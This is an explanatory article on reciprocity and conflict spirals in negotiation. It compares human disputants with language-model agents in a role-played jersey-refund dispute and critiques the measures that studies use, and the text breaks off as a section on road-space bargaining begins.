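# Reciprocity and escalation when language models negotiate

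## Reciprocity, escalation and how they are measured in negotiation

In a negotiation, parties whose aims partly conflict exchange offers and arguments to try to reach an agreement. Much of what each party does is a response to the other. A buyer who raises her offer often gets a lower asking price in return, and a tenant who threatens to sue often gets a threat back. Social scientists call responding in kind *reciprocity*. When the moves are hostile and each one provokes the next, they call the sequence a *conflict spiral*, which can end in a breakdown that neither party wanted at the start.

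Researchers now study the same behaviour in large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, partly because these programs are starting to negotiate in practice. *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) lists procurement, dispute resolution and customer service among the areas where they are taking on consequential negotiating roles. Social scientists also use the models in place of people in simulated disputes, a practice that *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) evaluates. These simulations will mislead researchers if a model retaliates much more or much less readily than people do.

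### How a model agent takes its turn

A language model agent is a language model that takes a role, a goal and the transcript so far as input and produces the next message or action. An ordinary program runs the exchange. It sends the model the agent's instructions (who it is, what each issue is worth to it and which moves are open) along with everything the two sides have written. The program adds the model's reply to the transcript, then does the same for the other party, which has its own role and goal and is often played by a copy of the same model. The loop runs until one side accepts or walks away, or the rounds run out.

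*Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (Zhou, Chen and Li, 2026) uses a loop of this kind. Two agents, one acting for self-driving cars and one for cars with human drivers, bargain over shares of a road. On each turn, an agent writes a private note with a target, and a public message with a claim. The other agent receives only the public message and claim. The agent that moves second in a round has the first agent's message and claim in its input when it replies.

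A model's reply can depend on the other side's last message because the model computes the reply from a text that includes that message. Replacing a friendly message with a threat will change the probabilities of the words that follow, but only an experiment can show how much and in which direction. The text also includes the agent's own earlier messages and its instructions. An agent may therefore stay rude simply because it was rude before. Kwon and colleagues, who had models argue over a mis-sold basketball jersey, told each agent to offer at least one compromise or concession whenever it rejected an offer. A concession from such an agent may be due more to that instruction than to anything its opponent did.

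### Definitions

Reciprocity here means answering the other side's move with a move of the same kind *more often than one would make it anyway*. This comparison is needed because someone who threatens everybody will also threaten people who threaten him, and we can't learn from that how he responds to threats.

"The same kind" of move can be defined strictly or loosely. In *Talking it through*, a review of research on communication in negotiation, Adair and Loewenstein (2013) call a sequence "reciprocal" only when the moves match exactly, as when one side discloses its priorities and the other does the same. They call it "complementary" when the two sides use different tactics for the same purpose. For example, a stubborn argument and a threat to walk away in reply are both attempts to claim value for the speaker. A sequence is "structural" when a competitive move follows a cooperative one,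 or the reverse, and it can mark the point where the negotiation shifts from one mood to the other. Counting only exact matches will therefore give a lower measure of reciprocity than treating all hostile moves as the same kind, even in the same transcript.

Escalation is a move more hostile or more demanding than the one before it. Pruitt (2007), in *Social Conflict*, describes it as a ladder of tactics in which demands replace requests, angry statements replace demands, and threats replace angry statements. One side can escalate alone, as in Pruitt's example of a chair whose meeting has wandered off topic, who first suggests returning to the topic, then demands it, and finally pounds on the table. In a conflict spiral, both sides escalate, each in response to the other's most recent move. De-escalation is answering a hostile move with one that isn't hostile.

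The ladder is a little too neat for experiments, because it puts different things on one scale. It helps to separate three of them:

- **Tone** is how a message sounds, from courteous to insulting.
- **Demand** is what the party asks for, such as the price or the share of the road.
- **Action** is what the party does, like walking out, posting a damaging review or deleting the other side's files.

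A negotiator's tone and demands can change independently. A seller can raise her price politely or lower it while swearing at the buyer. Negotiators also leave many threats unfulfilled and take some actions without warning. Zhou and colleagues therefore code tone and demand separately, labeling each turn for its attitude and for whether the claim rose, stayed the same or fell. In their negotiations, an agent under verbal pressure sometimes lowered its claim while its language stayed confrontational. Either label alone would have missed this combination.

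### What research on people has found

In 1960 the American sociologist Alvin Gouldner proposed that nearly every society holds its members to a norm of reciprocity. The encyclopedia article *Reciprocity, Norm of* explains that under this norm people should help, and not injure, those who have helped them, and others may penalise those who fail to reciprocate. Gouldner exempted only a few people, including the very young, the sick and the old. The norm concerns what people think they ought to do, whereas experiments on negotiation mostly measure whether one kind of move tends to follow another. The norm may explain this pattern in people, but finding the pattern in a language model does not establish that the model holds a norm.

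People can also reciprocate harm differently from help. In five experiments with 330 children, *Paying Back People Who Harmed Us but Not People Who Helped Us* reports that four- to eight-year-olds retaliated against the particular person who had harmed them. They did not single out the person who had helped them in the same way, although they remembered who it was. Evidence that a party returns threats therefore does not show that it returns concessions, so an experimenter has to test the two separately.

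Even among adults, a move does not always prompt a similar one. Vaccaro and Curhan describe a prediction from personality research that people tend to respond to warmth with warmth but to dominance with submission. Responses also depend on the setting. Rakshit, Hale and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution*, draw on earlier studies to contrast deals with disputes. In a deal, the parties are trying to start a relationship and can usually go elsewhere, and a show of anger tends to bring compromise. In a dispute, they are stuck in a relationship that has gone wrong, and anger provokes retaliation. Results about haggling over a price therefore cannot be assumed to hold for disputes.

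Negotiation researchers rely most on Pruitt's account of how quarrels grow. Each hostile action gives the other side another grievance and so makes it more punitive, which gives the first side a new reason to be hostile. He illustrates this with a Kentucky coal mine where miners held 27 wildcat strikes between 1978 and 1980. The managers fired miners and took the union to court, and 115 miners eventually spent a night in jail. The strikes continued. Bomb threats, sabotage and theft followed, and miners began coming to work with guns in their cars.

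Pruitt says that most escalation subsides fairly quickly, as when a couple shout at each other about money and then apologise. Escalation that lasts often involves what he calls one-sided vision, where each party believes it is only defending itself. His example is Ronald Reagan's remark about the Soviet arms build-up that "they are racing and we are simply trying to keep up." Groups are more prone to escalation than individuals, and once a group has organised around a grievance, its leaders and activists acquire an interest in keeping the conflict going.

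Some of this has no obvious counterpart in a language model agent. An agent usually starts each negotiation with no record of earlier ones unless its operators supply notes. Within a single negotiation, though, the transcript contains every grievance word for word, and each hostile turn adds another.

The standard framework for describing how people get out of an escalation spiral sorts what negotiators say into interests, rights and power. A tenant with a broken boiler appeals to interests if she says that her baby is ill and asks what is holding up the repair, to rights if she cites the lease, and to power if she threatens to withhold the rent. *Strategic Use of Interests, Rights, and Power to Resolve Disputes* (Lytle, Brett and Shapiro, 1999) reports that negotiators cycle through all three and commonly reciprocate. They are especially likely to reciprocate power. *Rehearsal* (2023), which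 describes a system for practising conflict resolution with a language model as the opponent, builds on the observation that a power move tends to get a power move back, and that parties who keep trading such moves or appeals to rights are unlikely to end productively.

In the central experiment on stopping conflict spirals, *Breaking the Bonds of Reciprocity in Negotiation*, Brett, Shapiro and Lytle (1998) tested three strategies and found that various kinds of communication could stop a spiral. *Strategic use of Interests, Rights and Power*, the American College of Chest Physicians' course summary of the 1999 essay, draws two pieces of advice from this work: to not reciprocate, and to pair any statement about rights or power with a proposal based on interests. For example, a tenant who cites the lease would also offer to be at home for the plumber on Tuesday. The second piece of advice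 is probably easier to follow, since it lets a negotiator keep her position while giving the other side something peaceful to answer.

Brett and colleagues also found that negotiations with relatively more returned hostility ended in more lopsided outcomes. This is a correlation, and causation could run either way, since a negotiator who sees that she is about to lose badly has more reason to lash out. But it fits the wider literature, including the laboratory and field studies reviewed by Adair and Loewenstein, in which returned competitive tactics are associated with poor agreements or none. Hostile exchanges sustain themselves, and Adair and Loewenstein describe a similar pattern in cooperation, where two negotiators who have settled into exchanging information become less and less likely to switch to threats.

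Game theorists have a much simpler model of answering in kind, called *tit-for-tat*. It is usually studied in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting always gives a player a better result in that round, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round, then copies the other player's previous move. It never defects first, retaliates against every defection, and resumes cooperating once the other player does. Two tit-for-tat players will cooperate indefinitely unless one defects by mistake.

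### When a spiral grows and when it fades

In *Three Types of Spirals*, Van Evera writes that "spiral" commonly means a conflict process in which each side's hostile behaviour elicits more from the other. Engineers call this positive feedback. Simple arithmetic can show when the hostility will grow without limit.

Suppose hostility can be scored, and each side's score is always a fixed multiple *r* of the other side's last score. The first remark scores 10 points.

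| Replies so far | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 8 | 12 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 14.4 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 24.9 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 61.9 |

If each party returns 0.8 times the hostility it receives, the tenth reply is only about a tenth as hostile as the opening remark. At 1.2 times, the tenth reply is about six times as hostile as that remark. The two cases look similar in a single exchange, where a remark that scores 10 points for hostility gets a reply that scores 8 or 12.

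The two sides can have different multiples, *a* for the first party and *b* for the second. If the first party makes a remark with a hostility of 10, the second responds with 10 × *b*, and the first then responds with 10 × *b* × *a*. Each full round therefore multiplies hostility by *a* × *b*, and the spiral grows if that product is above 1 and fades if it is below. With both at 0.8 the product is 0.64, and with both at 1.2 it is 1.44. If one party is at 1.2 and the other at 0.8, the product is 0.96, so the quarrel slowly fades even though one party always hits back harder. The advice not to reciprocate rests on this arithmetic, since one calm party can be enough to end the spiral if its multiple is low enough. Against an opponent at 1.5, a multiple of 0.8 is too high, because the product is 1.2. If both sides copy exactly, as tit-for-tat players do, the product is 1 and they keep returning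 a single hostile move at the same strength.

At *r* = 0.8 the quarrel fades, but the replies that follow that first remark still add up to 40 points of hostility, four times the original.

The model is more realistic if each party also has some hostility *c* that it shows regardless of what the other side does, on top of its response to the other side. Two parties with a *c* of 2 and an *r* of 0.8 settle at 10 points each, the same level as two parties with a *c* of 10 and an *r* of 0. The two transcripts could look equally unpleasant, but in the second pair neither party is responding to the other, so a conciliatory gesture would not make the other party less hostile.

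In practice, the multiple is not constant. People let small slights pass, and a negotiator who has already walked out can do little more. Pruitt and Nowak (2014), in *Attractor landscapes and reaction functions in escalation and de-escalation*, use an S-shaped curve, on which a party's response rises slowly at first, then steeply, then levels off. This curve allows two stable states, one calm and one escalated, and enough provocation can tip the pair from calm to escalated. They acknowledge that, when they wrote, only one study had used real-life measures and nobody had developed laboratory tasks to test their hypotheses. The fixed-multiple model is best used for thinking about which quantities to measure.

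### Measuring response in kind

To count responses, researchers first divide the transcript into units, which may be single words, sentences or whole turns, and label each one using a fixed scheme. Adair and Loewenstein show how much the resulting data depend on the scheme, using the example of a negotiator who reacts to a threat by shouting that he has plenty of other options. His reaction is a rejection followed by a threat under one scheme, and a defence followed by an attack under another. Under a third, it and the earlier threat form a single unit, an exchange of threats.

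Once the moves are labeled, the basic comparison is between the percentage of the time a party is hostile right after a hostile move and the percentage of the time it is hostile right after a peaceful one.

Suppose an agent has replied to 50 hostile moves and 50 peaceful ones. If 30 of its replies to the hostile moves were hostile (60%) and 10 of its replies to the peaceful ones were (20%), it is three times as likely to be hostile when provoked, which is reciprocity. If both rates are 60%, the agent is equally hostile whether or not it is provoked. The rate of hostile replies to hostile moves is the same in both cases, so it can't distinguish them on its own. Kwon and colleagues compute both rates, which are evidence of reciprocity only when compared. They call the rate of hostile replies to hostile moves "competitive reciprocity" and the rate of hostile replies to all other moves the "escalation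 ratio".

A gap between the two percentages is still not proof. Several factors can produce or hide such a gap, and they recur throughout the research on language models.

Two agents can seem to reciprocate hostility when something else is influencing both of them, such as a deadline. For example, each agent might be hostile on 20% of its turns in the first half of a negotiation and on 80% in the second half, as time runs out, without reacting to the other at all. Across all turns, each would then be hostile 68% of the time after a hostile move and 32% of the time after a peaceful one. That gap looks like strong reciprocity, but it arises only because hostile turns are concentrated late in the negotiation. Instructions can have the same effect. Zhou and colleagues told both agents to be aggressive in some negotiations and both to be fair in others, and pooling those negotiations would make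 hostile turns cluster even if no agent ever reacted. Comparing turns only within the same phase and under the same instructions partly corrects for this.

Longer dialogues give any pattern more chances to occur. Zhou and colleagues record a negotiation as containing "conflict escalation" if, at least once, an agent raises its claim after the other has pushed or dismissed it. An agent can't raise a claim before its second turn, so there are two chances for this to happen in a negotiation that settles in round two and eight in one that runs all five rounds. If the probability were 10% each time, regardless of the outcome, the pattern would appear in 19% of the two-round negotiations and 57% of the five-round ones. Every breakdown in their design runs the full five rounds, which biases this measure towards finding more conflict in failed negotiations. Counting occurrences per opportunity avoids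 this bias.

Labelling thousands of turns by hand is slow, so researchers usually have a language model do it, and it makes mistakes. The model that Kwon and colleagues used was right 81% of the time across nine categories. Human coders agreed so little when they labelled from scratch that the team instead had them judge whether the model's labels were right. Random errors make a real effect look smaller. For example, if half of the moves being answered are hostile, and negotiators reply with hostility to 60% of those and 20% of the rest, a classifier that wrongly labels one move in five would put the rates at about 51% and 37%.

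Systematic errors can be worse than random ones because they can make an effect appear where none exists. The classifier in the study by Zhou and colleagues receives the opponent's previous message along with the message it has to label. This context is useful because a curt "no" means different things after different questions. But if a threat in the previous message makes the classifier slightly more likely to label the reply as hostile, the labels will show reciprocity whether or not the agents reciprocated.

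Researchers can address most of these problems with an experiment that scripts one side and randomises its moves. A coin toss decides whether the scripted party sends a threat or a civil message at a given turn, so the threats don't depend on the deadline, the instructions or the mood of the conversation. Any difference in the replies must then come from the message. The classifier that labels the replies may still be swayed by context, but researchers can reduce this problem by hiding the scripted message from it.

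It is hard to keep a human negotiator's behavior constant. Vaccaro and Curhan point out that people interpret the same instructions differently and drift in response to whoever they face, so an actor told to stay hostile may soften. They propose using AI agents instead, because researchers can set an agent's warmth and dominance and keep them constant, even when the other side is hostile. The idea is attractive, but an agent with the transcript in its input may also drift, so researchers need to check that it stays steady, which a fixed script would make unnecessary.

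Researchers can run more controlled experiments on a language model than on a person. For example, they can stop a transcript at the sixth turn, add a threat to one copy and a polite refusal to another, and have the model generate the next reply a few hundred times from each. Everything before the added message is identical in both copies, including any earlier rudeness by the model itself.

Because a scripted party doesn't react, the experiment shows only one side's half of a spiral. In the feedback model, it estimates *a* and leaves *b* unknown. To find out whether two agents would spiral, a researcher has to repeat the experiment with the roles reversed, or let both agents negotiate unscripted and accept the resulting confounds.

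## A purchase dispute argued by people and by language models

People and language models have both role-played the same dispute over the purchase of a basketball jersey, with neither side following a script. The transcripts have the confounds of any unscripted negotiation, but there are thousands of them, and they allow a direct comparison of how people and models respond to hostility.

The human transcripts come from the KObe DISpute corpus, which Hale, Rakshit and colleagues describe in *KODIS* (2025). They recruited 4,061 people from more than 75 countries through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and made each of them a buyer or a seller.

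### The dispute and the money at stake

The buyer ordered what she thought was a Kobe Bryant jersey for her sick nephew but received a different jersey. The seller believes that his listing never named a player and that all sales are final. Each has also read that the other posted a damaging review. An expert in dispute resolution helped write the two parties' briefings, which contradict each other on the facts, so each can honestly think the other is lying.

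The buyer and seller have four things to settle: the refund (full, partial or none), the buyer's review, the seller's review, and who apologises. Before the chat, each participant divides 100 points among the outcomes they want. The two then take turns sending messages, and after eight messages either can make a final offer or walk away. Each participant receives $3.50, plus a bonus of up to $3 based on the points they win. If the talks fail, the bonus is $0.70.

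A buyer might put 70 points on the refund and 30 on an apology. If she gets the apology and a partial refund, which counts as half, she scores 0.5 × 70 + 30 = 65 points and earns 65% of the bonus, or $1.95. A failed negotiation pays $0.70, the same as a deal worth about 23 points, so a buyer whose best offer is worth 20 points makes more money by leaving. Some participants in the corpus may have walked away for this reason rather than out of anger.

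Rakshit and colleagues analysed 2,025 disputes from the corpus, which averaged 10.7 messages each. The parties failed to agree in 19% of them, compared with 3% in a similar corpus of campsite negotiations, where people were making a deal rather than settling a grievance. The failure rate was 33% in the quarter of disputes whose parties reported the most frustration and 6% in the quarter whose parties reported the least. However, participants filled in that questionnaire after the dispute, so failing to agree may itself have led them to report more frustration.

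### Returned anger and returned compassion

To track emotions from message to message, Rakshit and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o each message along with the conversation so far. The model scored each message for anger, compassion, joy, fear, sadness, surprise and "neutral", with the scores adding up to 1. The team then averaged the scores at each turn, separately for buyers and sellers and for disputes that ended in agreement or impasse.

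Buyers started out angrier than sellers whether the dispute ended in agreement or impasse, but the two kinds of dispute diverged almost immediately after the first round. In disputes that ended in impasse, sellers responded to the buyers' anger with their own, and the buyers grew angrier still. Sellers stayed calm in the disputes that ended in agreement, and the buyers' anger faded. This pattern is consistent with a conflict spiral in which the seller's response determines whether hostility grows or dies out.

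One of the failed disputes escalates almost step by step. Each party first states terms. The seller then calls the buyer a liar and says he will update his bad review. She says she could post a screenshot of his listing, and he says he will report her for fraud. She says she will go to the Attorney General, and he walks away.

The averages are consistent with a spiral but don't prove one. The team sorted the disputes by how they ended, so anything that makes a dispute hard to settle could also produce the angry curves. Suppose a seller has put nearly all his points on refusing a refund, and the buyer has put nearly all of hers on getting one. Both may become angry and fail to agree because no good deal exists, even if neither is reacting to the other's anger. The sellers' anger differs between the two groups so early that the timing somewhat favours the spiral. But buyers' first messages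 can still differ in ways that an anger score misses, such as how insulting the accusation is.

Compassion followed a similar pattern in disputes that ended in agreement. Sellers in these disputes began with more of it, and buyers returned it. A seller can say he is sorry to hear about the nephew without conceding any of the four issues. Rakshit and colleagues think the dispute literature has concentrated on anger and paid too little attention to this pattern.

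Acknowledging the other party's feelings before proposing a remedy has some experimental support, at least among models. *Reducing Conversational Escalation in Large Language Model Dialogue with Nonviolent Communication Constraints* (2026) describes a prompt that makes a model do this. In one example, a model without the prompt answered a complaint with a list of practical solutions, and the conversation scored −1 on a scale from −2 (much escalation) to +2 (much de-escalation). With the prompt, the same complaint scored +2. When the simulated users were highly resistant, the prompt mostly turned escalation into stalemate. Real customers may notice sooner than simulated ones that the acknowledgments follow a formula.

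If anger causes impasses, reducing it should prevent some of them. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) had 164 people play the seller against GPT-4o, with GPT-5 mediating a third of the disputes. The sellers' negative emotion fell from 0.24 before a mediator's message to 0.18 after it. Of the mediated disputes, 47% failed, compared with 54% of those without a mediator. The 95% interval for this difference runs from 25 percentage points fewer failures to 11 points more, so there were too few disputes to tell whether mediation reduced failures. The mediator also suggested trade-offs, so even a clear reduction would not have shown that lowering anger caused it.

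The emotion scores predict how satisfied people feel afterwards. Participants rated the deal, the fairness of the process, their relationship with the other party and their own conduct. In a sample of 406 disputes, Rakshit and colleagues found that average emotion explained about 27% of the variation in these ratings, and almost half of the variation in buyers' ratings of the process and the relationship. In earlier research on deal-making, the figure was about 5%. A high figure for satisfaction doesn't mean that the scores can predict which talks will fail.

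The predictions were less accurate for South Africans than for Americans. When Hale and colleagues fitted the relationship on half of the disputes between Americans, it explained 24% of the variation in the other half but only 5% among pairs of South Africans. The team suspects both that the model misjudges anger in South African messages and that anger has different effects there. The labels are also imperfect for Americans. When Hale and Gratch compared a later model's scores with those of human raters, the correlation was 0.58 for anger and 0.44 for compassion, but only 0.03 for fear. Conclusions about anger are therefore better supported than conclusions about most other emotions.

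### The same dispute between two copies of a model

Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue*, had four models argue over the jersey: OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. For each model, they ran 250 disputes in which one copy played the buyer and another the seller. They compared these with the 248 human disputes in which both participants had completed a personality questionnaire. Each agent received the story, a set of priorities and a personality, and the team drew the personalities so that the agents as a group resembled the people.

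The team measured anger with EmoBERTa, a smaller language model for recognising emotion in conversation, which scores each message from 0 to 1. They plotted the scores over each dialogue and took the area under the curve, which amounts to the average anger. They published the human average and each model's distance from it. The anger column below is the sum of the two.

| | Average anger | Ended in a walk-away | Average rounds |
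|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.286 | 13% | 5.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.469 | 22% | 6.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.472 | 18% | 8.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.498 | 53% | 11.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.653 | 0% | 7.3 |

Every model expressed more anger than people did, although language models are better known for being agreeable. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) reports nearly the opposite for other simulated conversations, in which models used fewer words of disagreement and negation than people. The scenario may explain the difference. The jersey prompt includes two reasons for anger, a terminally ill nephew and an insulting review, and a model that follows its role closely will mention them.

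Claude expressed the most anger of the models and almost never walked away. Gemini expressed much less anger but walked away in more than half of its dialogues, about four times as often as people did. Models that expressed more anger therefore did not necessarily walk away more often. Gemini's dialogues were also twice as long as the human ones, so its walkaways look more like the result of deadlock than of anger.

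This doesn't contradict the human finding, which compares disputes within one population. Gemini's angrier dialogues could still have failed more often than its calmer ones. Models may differ in how much hostility it takes before they walk away from a negotiation.

Claude's score may also overstate how hostile it was. In a sample dialogue from Kwon and colleagues, the buyer and seller start with angry complaints (0.93 and 0.98) and end by agreeing that both reviews will come down, the seller will apologise and the buyer will go without a refund. The area under the curve for this dialogue is 0.66, close to Claude's average, yet some of its high-scoring messages are quite polite. In one (0.87), the buyer thanks the seller for offering to remove his review and says she doesn't need a refund if he could please apologise. In another (0.83), she says they both feel hurt and proposes a swap. EmoBERTa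 may be responding more to the grievance these messages mention than to their tone, and most messages in this dialogue repeat the grievance.

Claude's mix of statements also suggests that much of its anger lies in its choice of words. The team sorted every statement into categories such as threats, facts and proposals, and measured how far each model's mix was from the human one, on a scale where 0 means no difference. Claude's gap was 0.018, and the other models' gaps were between 0.102 and 0.125. Claude therefore threatened, explained and made offers in almost the same proportions as people did, even though it was more than twice as angry.

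Explicitly telling a model to be angry can make a deal much less likely. In *Deal Me Maybe* (Luca, Singh and Lepri, 2026), agents haggled over the prices of consumer products. Buyers told to be angry reached a deal 0.39% of the time, compared with 15% for buyers assigned no emotion. Both figures are low partly because half of the negotiations gave the buyer a budget below the seller's cost. The anger instruction also told agents to respond firmly, but the label alone gave consistent results. Those models seem to have treated an instruction to be angry as including an instruction not to settle. Claude had no such instruction in the jersey dispute, and it remained ready to settle despite its angry wording.

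### Do the two sides move together?

An average doesn't show when anger rises and falls, so Kwon and colleagues compared its course using dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses one curve to fit another before measuring the remaining distance. Two disputes that start angry and then calm down count as similar even if one takes twice as long. The average distance was 0.86 between two human disputes, 1.05 between a human dispute and a GPT-4.1 dialogue, and about 1.3 between a human dispute and a GPT-4.1 mini dialogue. GPT-4.1 was the closest of the four models. Human disputes also varied more among themselves than any model's did, so a researcher who simulates many disputes with one model will get less variety than people would produce.

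The researchers also measured how much each party picks up the other's wording, which psychologists call linguistic entrainment. For each message, they took the closest of the other party's next three replies. The distance between two messages is how far the words of the first must move to reach the words of the second on a map that places words with similar meanings near each other. The researchers averaged these distances and divided the result by the typical distance in the conversation as a whole. The division adjusts for words that both parties use because of the topic, such as "refund" in an argument about a jersey.

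People averaged 0.311 for matching a partner's wording, and every model came within 0.014 of that, with GPT-4.1 within 0.004. So models that differ greatly in anger and in walking away can still match a partner's wording about as much as people do. The published gaps are absolute, so they don't show whether a model did this slightly more or slightly less than people. Similar matching also occurs outside disputes. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026), which examines existing conversations between people and chatbots, finds that people adapt their style to a model about as much as to another person.

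### Counting replies in kind

In their 2026 study, Kwon and colleagues turned to what the parties do in reply to each other. They used the human disputes again, together with 500 dialogues between copies of GPT-4o mini and 250 each for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Their labels extend the scheme of interests, rights and power:

| Group | Category | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Proposal | A concrete way to settle |
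| | Concession | A change of position in response to a proposal |
| | Interests | Needs, wants and concerns |
| | Positive expectations | Shared goals, optimism about a settlement |
| Neutral | Facts | Giving or asking for information |
| | Procedure | How the conversation should go, greetings |
| Competitive | Power | Threats and accusations |
| | Rights | Rules, norms and fairness |
| Residual | | Mostly thanks, apologies and "OK" |

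"Competitive" here covers more than hostile moves. A seller who politely explains that his policy rules out refunds has made a competitive move, and so has a seller who calls the buyer a crook.

The team uses these labels to compute two measures for each party. Competitive reciprocity is the share of the partner's competitive moves that the party answers competitively, and the escalation ratio is the share of the partner's other moves that it answers competitively. The team adds a de-escalation ratio, which is the share of the partner's competitive moves that the party answers non-competitively.

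In an invented dispute, a buyer accuses a seller of fraud, and the seller cites his no-returns policy. When she explains that the jersey was for a sick child, he threatens to warn other sellers about her. She threatens to post a second bad review, and he offers a partial refund. She proposes that they both remove their reviews, and he agrees to remove his. She asks what the listing said, and he tells her. She calls him a liar, and he calls her one too. When she threatens to go to the authorities, he leaves without answering.

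| Buyer's moves | Competitive reply | Other reply | No reply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Not competitive | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The seller's competitive reciprocity is 2/4, or 50%. His escalation ratio is 1/3, or 33%, and his de-escalation ratio is 1/4, or 25%.

Competitive reciprocity and de-escalation are both measured as shares of the buyer's competitive moves. Of the four such moves here, two got a competitive reply (50%), one got another kind of reply (25%) and one got no reply (25%). Apart from unanswered moves, de-escalation is therefore one minus competitive reciprocity. A study that reports both has measured one thing twice, so a model's low competitive reciprocity and high de-escalation are not independent results.

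This holds only if every turn has a single label. The annotators split turns into smaller statements, so a turn such as "I'll take the review down, but you're still a liar" can have two. The published figures suggest that some turns had more than one label. If the ratios were exact complements, anything that raised one would lower the other by the same amount, but the regression coefficients don't follow this pattern. In GPT-4o mini's regressions, the coefficient for being the seller is +13.3 for competitive reciprocity and −7.6 for de-escalation. In the human regressions, the corresponding coefficients are +8.4 and +0.4.

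Neither ratio subtracts the base rate, which is how often a party is competitive regardless of what the other side does. In the invented dispute, the seller responds competitively to half of the buyer's competitive moves, but half of all his moves are competitive anyway.

The human data show why competitive reciprocity has to be read together with the escalation ratio. The regressions code sellers as +1 and buyers as −1, so the difference between the roles is twice the coefficient. Sellers answered competitive moves competitively 16.7 percentage points more often than buyers did, but they also answered all other moves competitively 16.5 points more often. They were therefore more competitive in general, rather than easier to provoke. The difference came from appeals to rules and fairness (rights), which made up about 17 points more of what sellers said than of what buyers said. Only sellers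 had a no-refunds policy to cite.

*MoltNet* (2026) shows how to account for the base rate of conflict. It studies MoltBook, a social network for AI agents, labeling replies to hostile comments as conflict, de-escalation or neutral, and compares the rate of conflict after early hostility with the rate across the site. Conflict was rare overall but considerably more likely once a thread had turned hostile. Threads on touchy subjects would show the same pattern even if agents didn't retaliate, but the comparison does rule out the possibility that agents are equally hostile everywhere.

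Subject to these cautions, the ratios differ between the models. Kwon and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini escalated more readily than the other models and reacted strongly to competitive moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mostly de-escalated and seldom escalated, which is another reason to doubt the 2025 study, where it had the highest anger score. People fell in between, with a more even balance of escalation and de-escalation.

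All three models reciprocated cooperative moves more consistently than people did, while people reciprocated competitive moves more often. The difference in cooperation may be due in large part to how often the models cooperated overall. They made proposals and concessions more often than people did, and the prompt required them to propose a compromise whenever they rejected an offer. An agent that makes an offer every turn will seem to reciprocate any offer it receives.

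People also changed tactics as the dispute went on. Extraverted participants mostly discussed facts early on, then moved to interests, proposals and concessions. GPT-4o mini and Gemini skipped most of the fact-finding and went straight to proposals, and the models generally conceded earlier than people did. Only Claude followed the human pattern, and only in part. Opening with an offer is odd in a dispute about what a listing said, although it may save time.

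### What personality prompts changed

Kwon and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a personality described in a prompt affects a model the way personality affects a person. They used the Big Five traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism (a tendency to become anxious or upset) and openness to experience. Each agent received 15 adjectives, three for each trait, with "very" in front for a strong trait and "a bit" for a weak one.

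The team then related nine outcomes, including the final score, walking away and the ratios above, to the five traits of the speaker and the five of the partner. That makes 90 coefficients for each group, of which four or five would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance alone. Seven passed in people, which is not far from what we would expect if personality made no difference to this dispute. Among the models, 18 passed for GPT-4o mini, 11 for Gemini and 7 for Claude. GPT-4o mini had twice as many dialogues as the others, which makes small effects easier to detect.

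People and models differ most clearly in the effect of agreeableness. Each step up the trait scale lowered the agent's score by 4.5 points in Gemini, 4.4 in GPT-4o mini and 2.5 in Claude, but the trait had no detectable effect on people's scores. Part of this drop may come from the study's design, because the researchers also made agreeable agents give more weight to apologies. More agreeable agents also escalated less, by 1.4 percentage points per step in GPT-4o mini and 2.5 in Claude. In people, no trait had a significant effect on competitive reciprocity, escalation or de-escalation.

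This makes sense because an adjective in a prompt works as an instruction that the model follows throughout, while a questionnaire only records how someone describes herself. A woman who is agreeable with her friends may still be willing to fight a seller who has called her a fraud.

Kwon and colleagues also conclude that GPT-4o mini and Gemini agents were more likely to abandon the talks when their personalities clashed with their partners', but their coefficients don't support this. For Gemini, the effect of an agent's own neuroticism on staying is −0.18 and the effect of its partner's is +0.18. GPT-4o mini's coefficients for openness are also equal and opposite. This pattern arises when exactly one party walks away in each failed dialogue. It shows that the more neurotic Gemini agent tended to be the one that left, but not whether mismatched pairs failed more often.

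### Role-play and newer models

All of this evidence comes from one invented dispute. The human participants were anonymous, had not actually lost a jersey and would never meet again, so they had less reason than real customers to be angry or to avoid conflict. The agents had no bonus to lose, and their prompts included sample dialogues and an instruction to negotiate over at least three issues. Kwon and colleagues did not test whether rewording these prompts would change the results. Claude might walk away much more or less often without the instruction to keep offering compromises.

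Anger scores from different studies aren't directly comparable. GPT-4o had to divide a fixed total among several emotions, so it gives a message that is both sad and angry a lower anger score than a purely angry one. EmoBERTa, which produced the human average of 0.286, works differently. Comparing people with models within one study avoids this problem, unless the classifier scores the same emotion differently in model prose than in human prose, as the sample Claude dialogue suggests it might.

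OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all since replaced the versions used in both studies, and nobody seems to have published a rerun of the jersey dispute between two models from 2026. The closest is Hale and Gratch's experiment, where the mediator was GPT-5 but the buyer was still GPT-4o. The 53% and the 0% therefore describe particular versions of Gemini and Claude under one prompt, and there is no good reason to expect their successors to behave the same way. Testing the newer models would be cheap, since labelling the moves in the 2025 study cost Kwon and colleagues about three cents a conversation.

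## Two model agents bargaining over road space

Zhou and colleagues had two agents bargain over a number, so anyone can check whether a demand rose or fell. In the jersey dispute, by contrast, researchers had to infer each party's demands from what it wrote.

### The rules and the instructions

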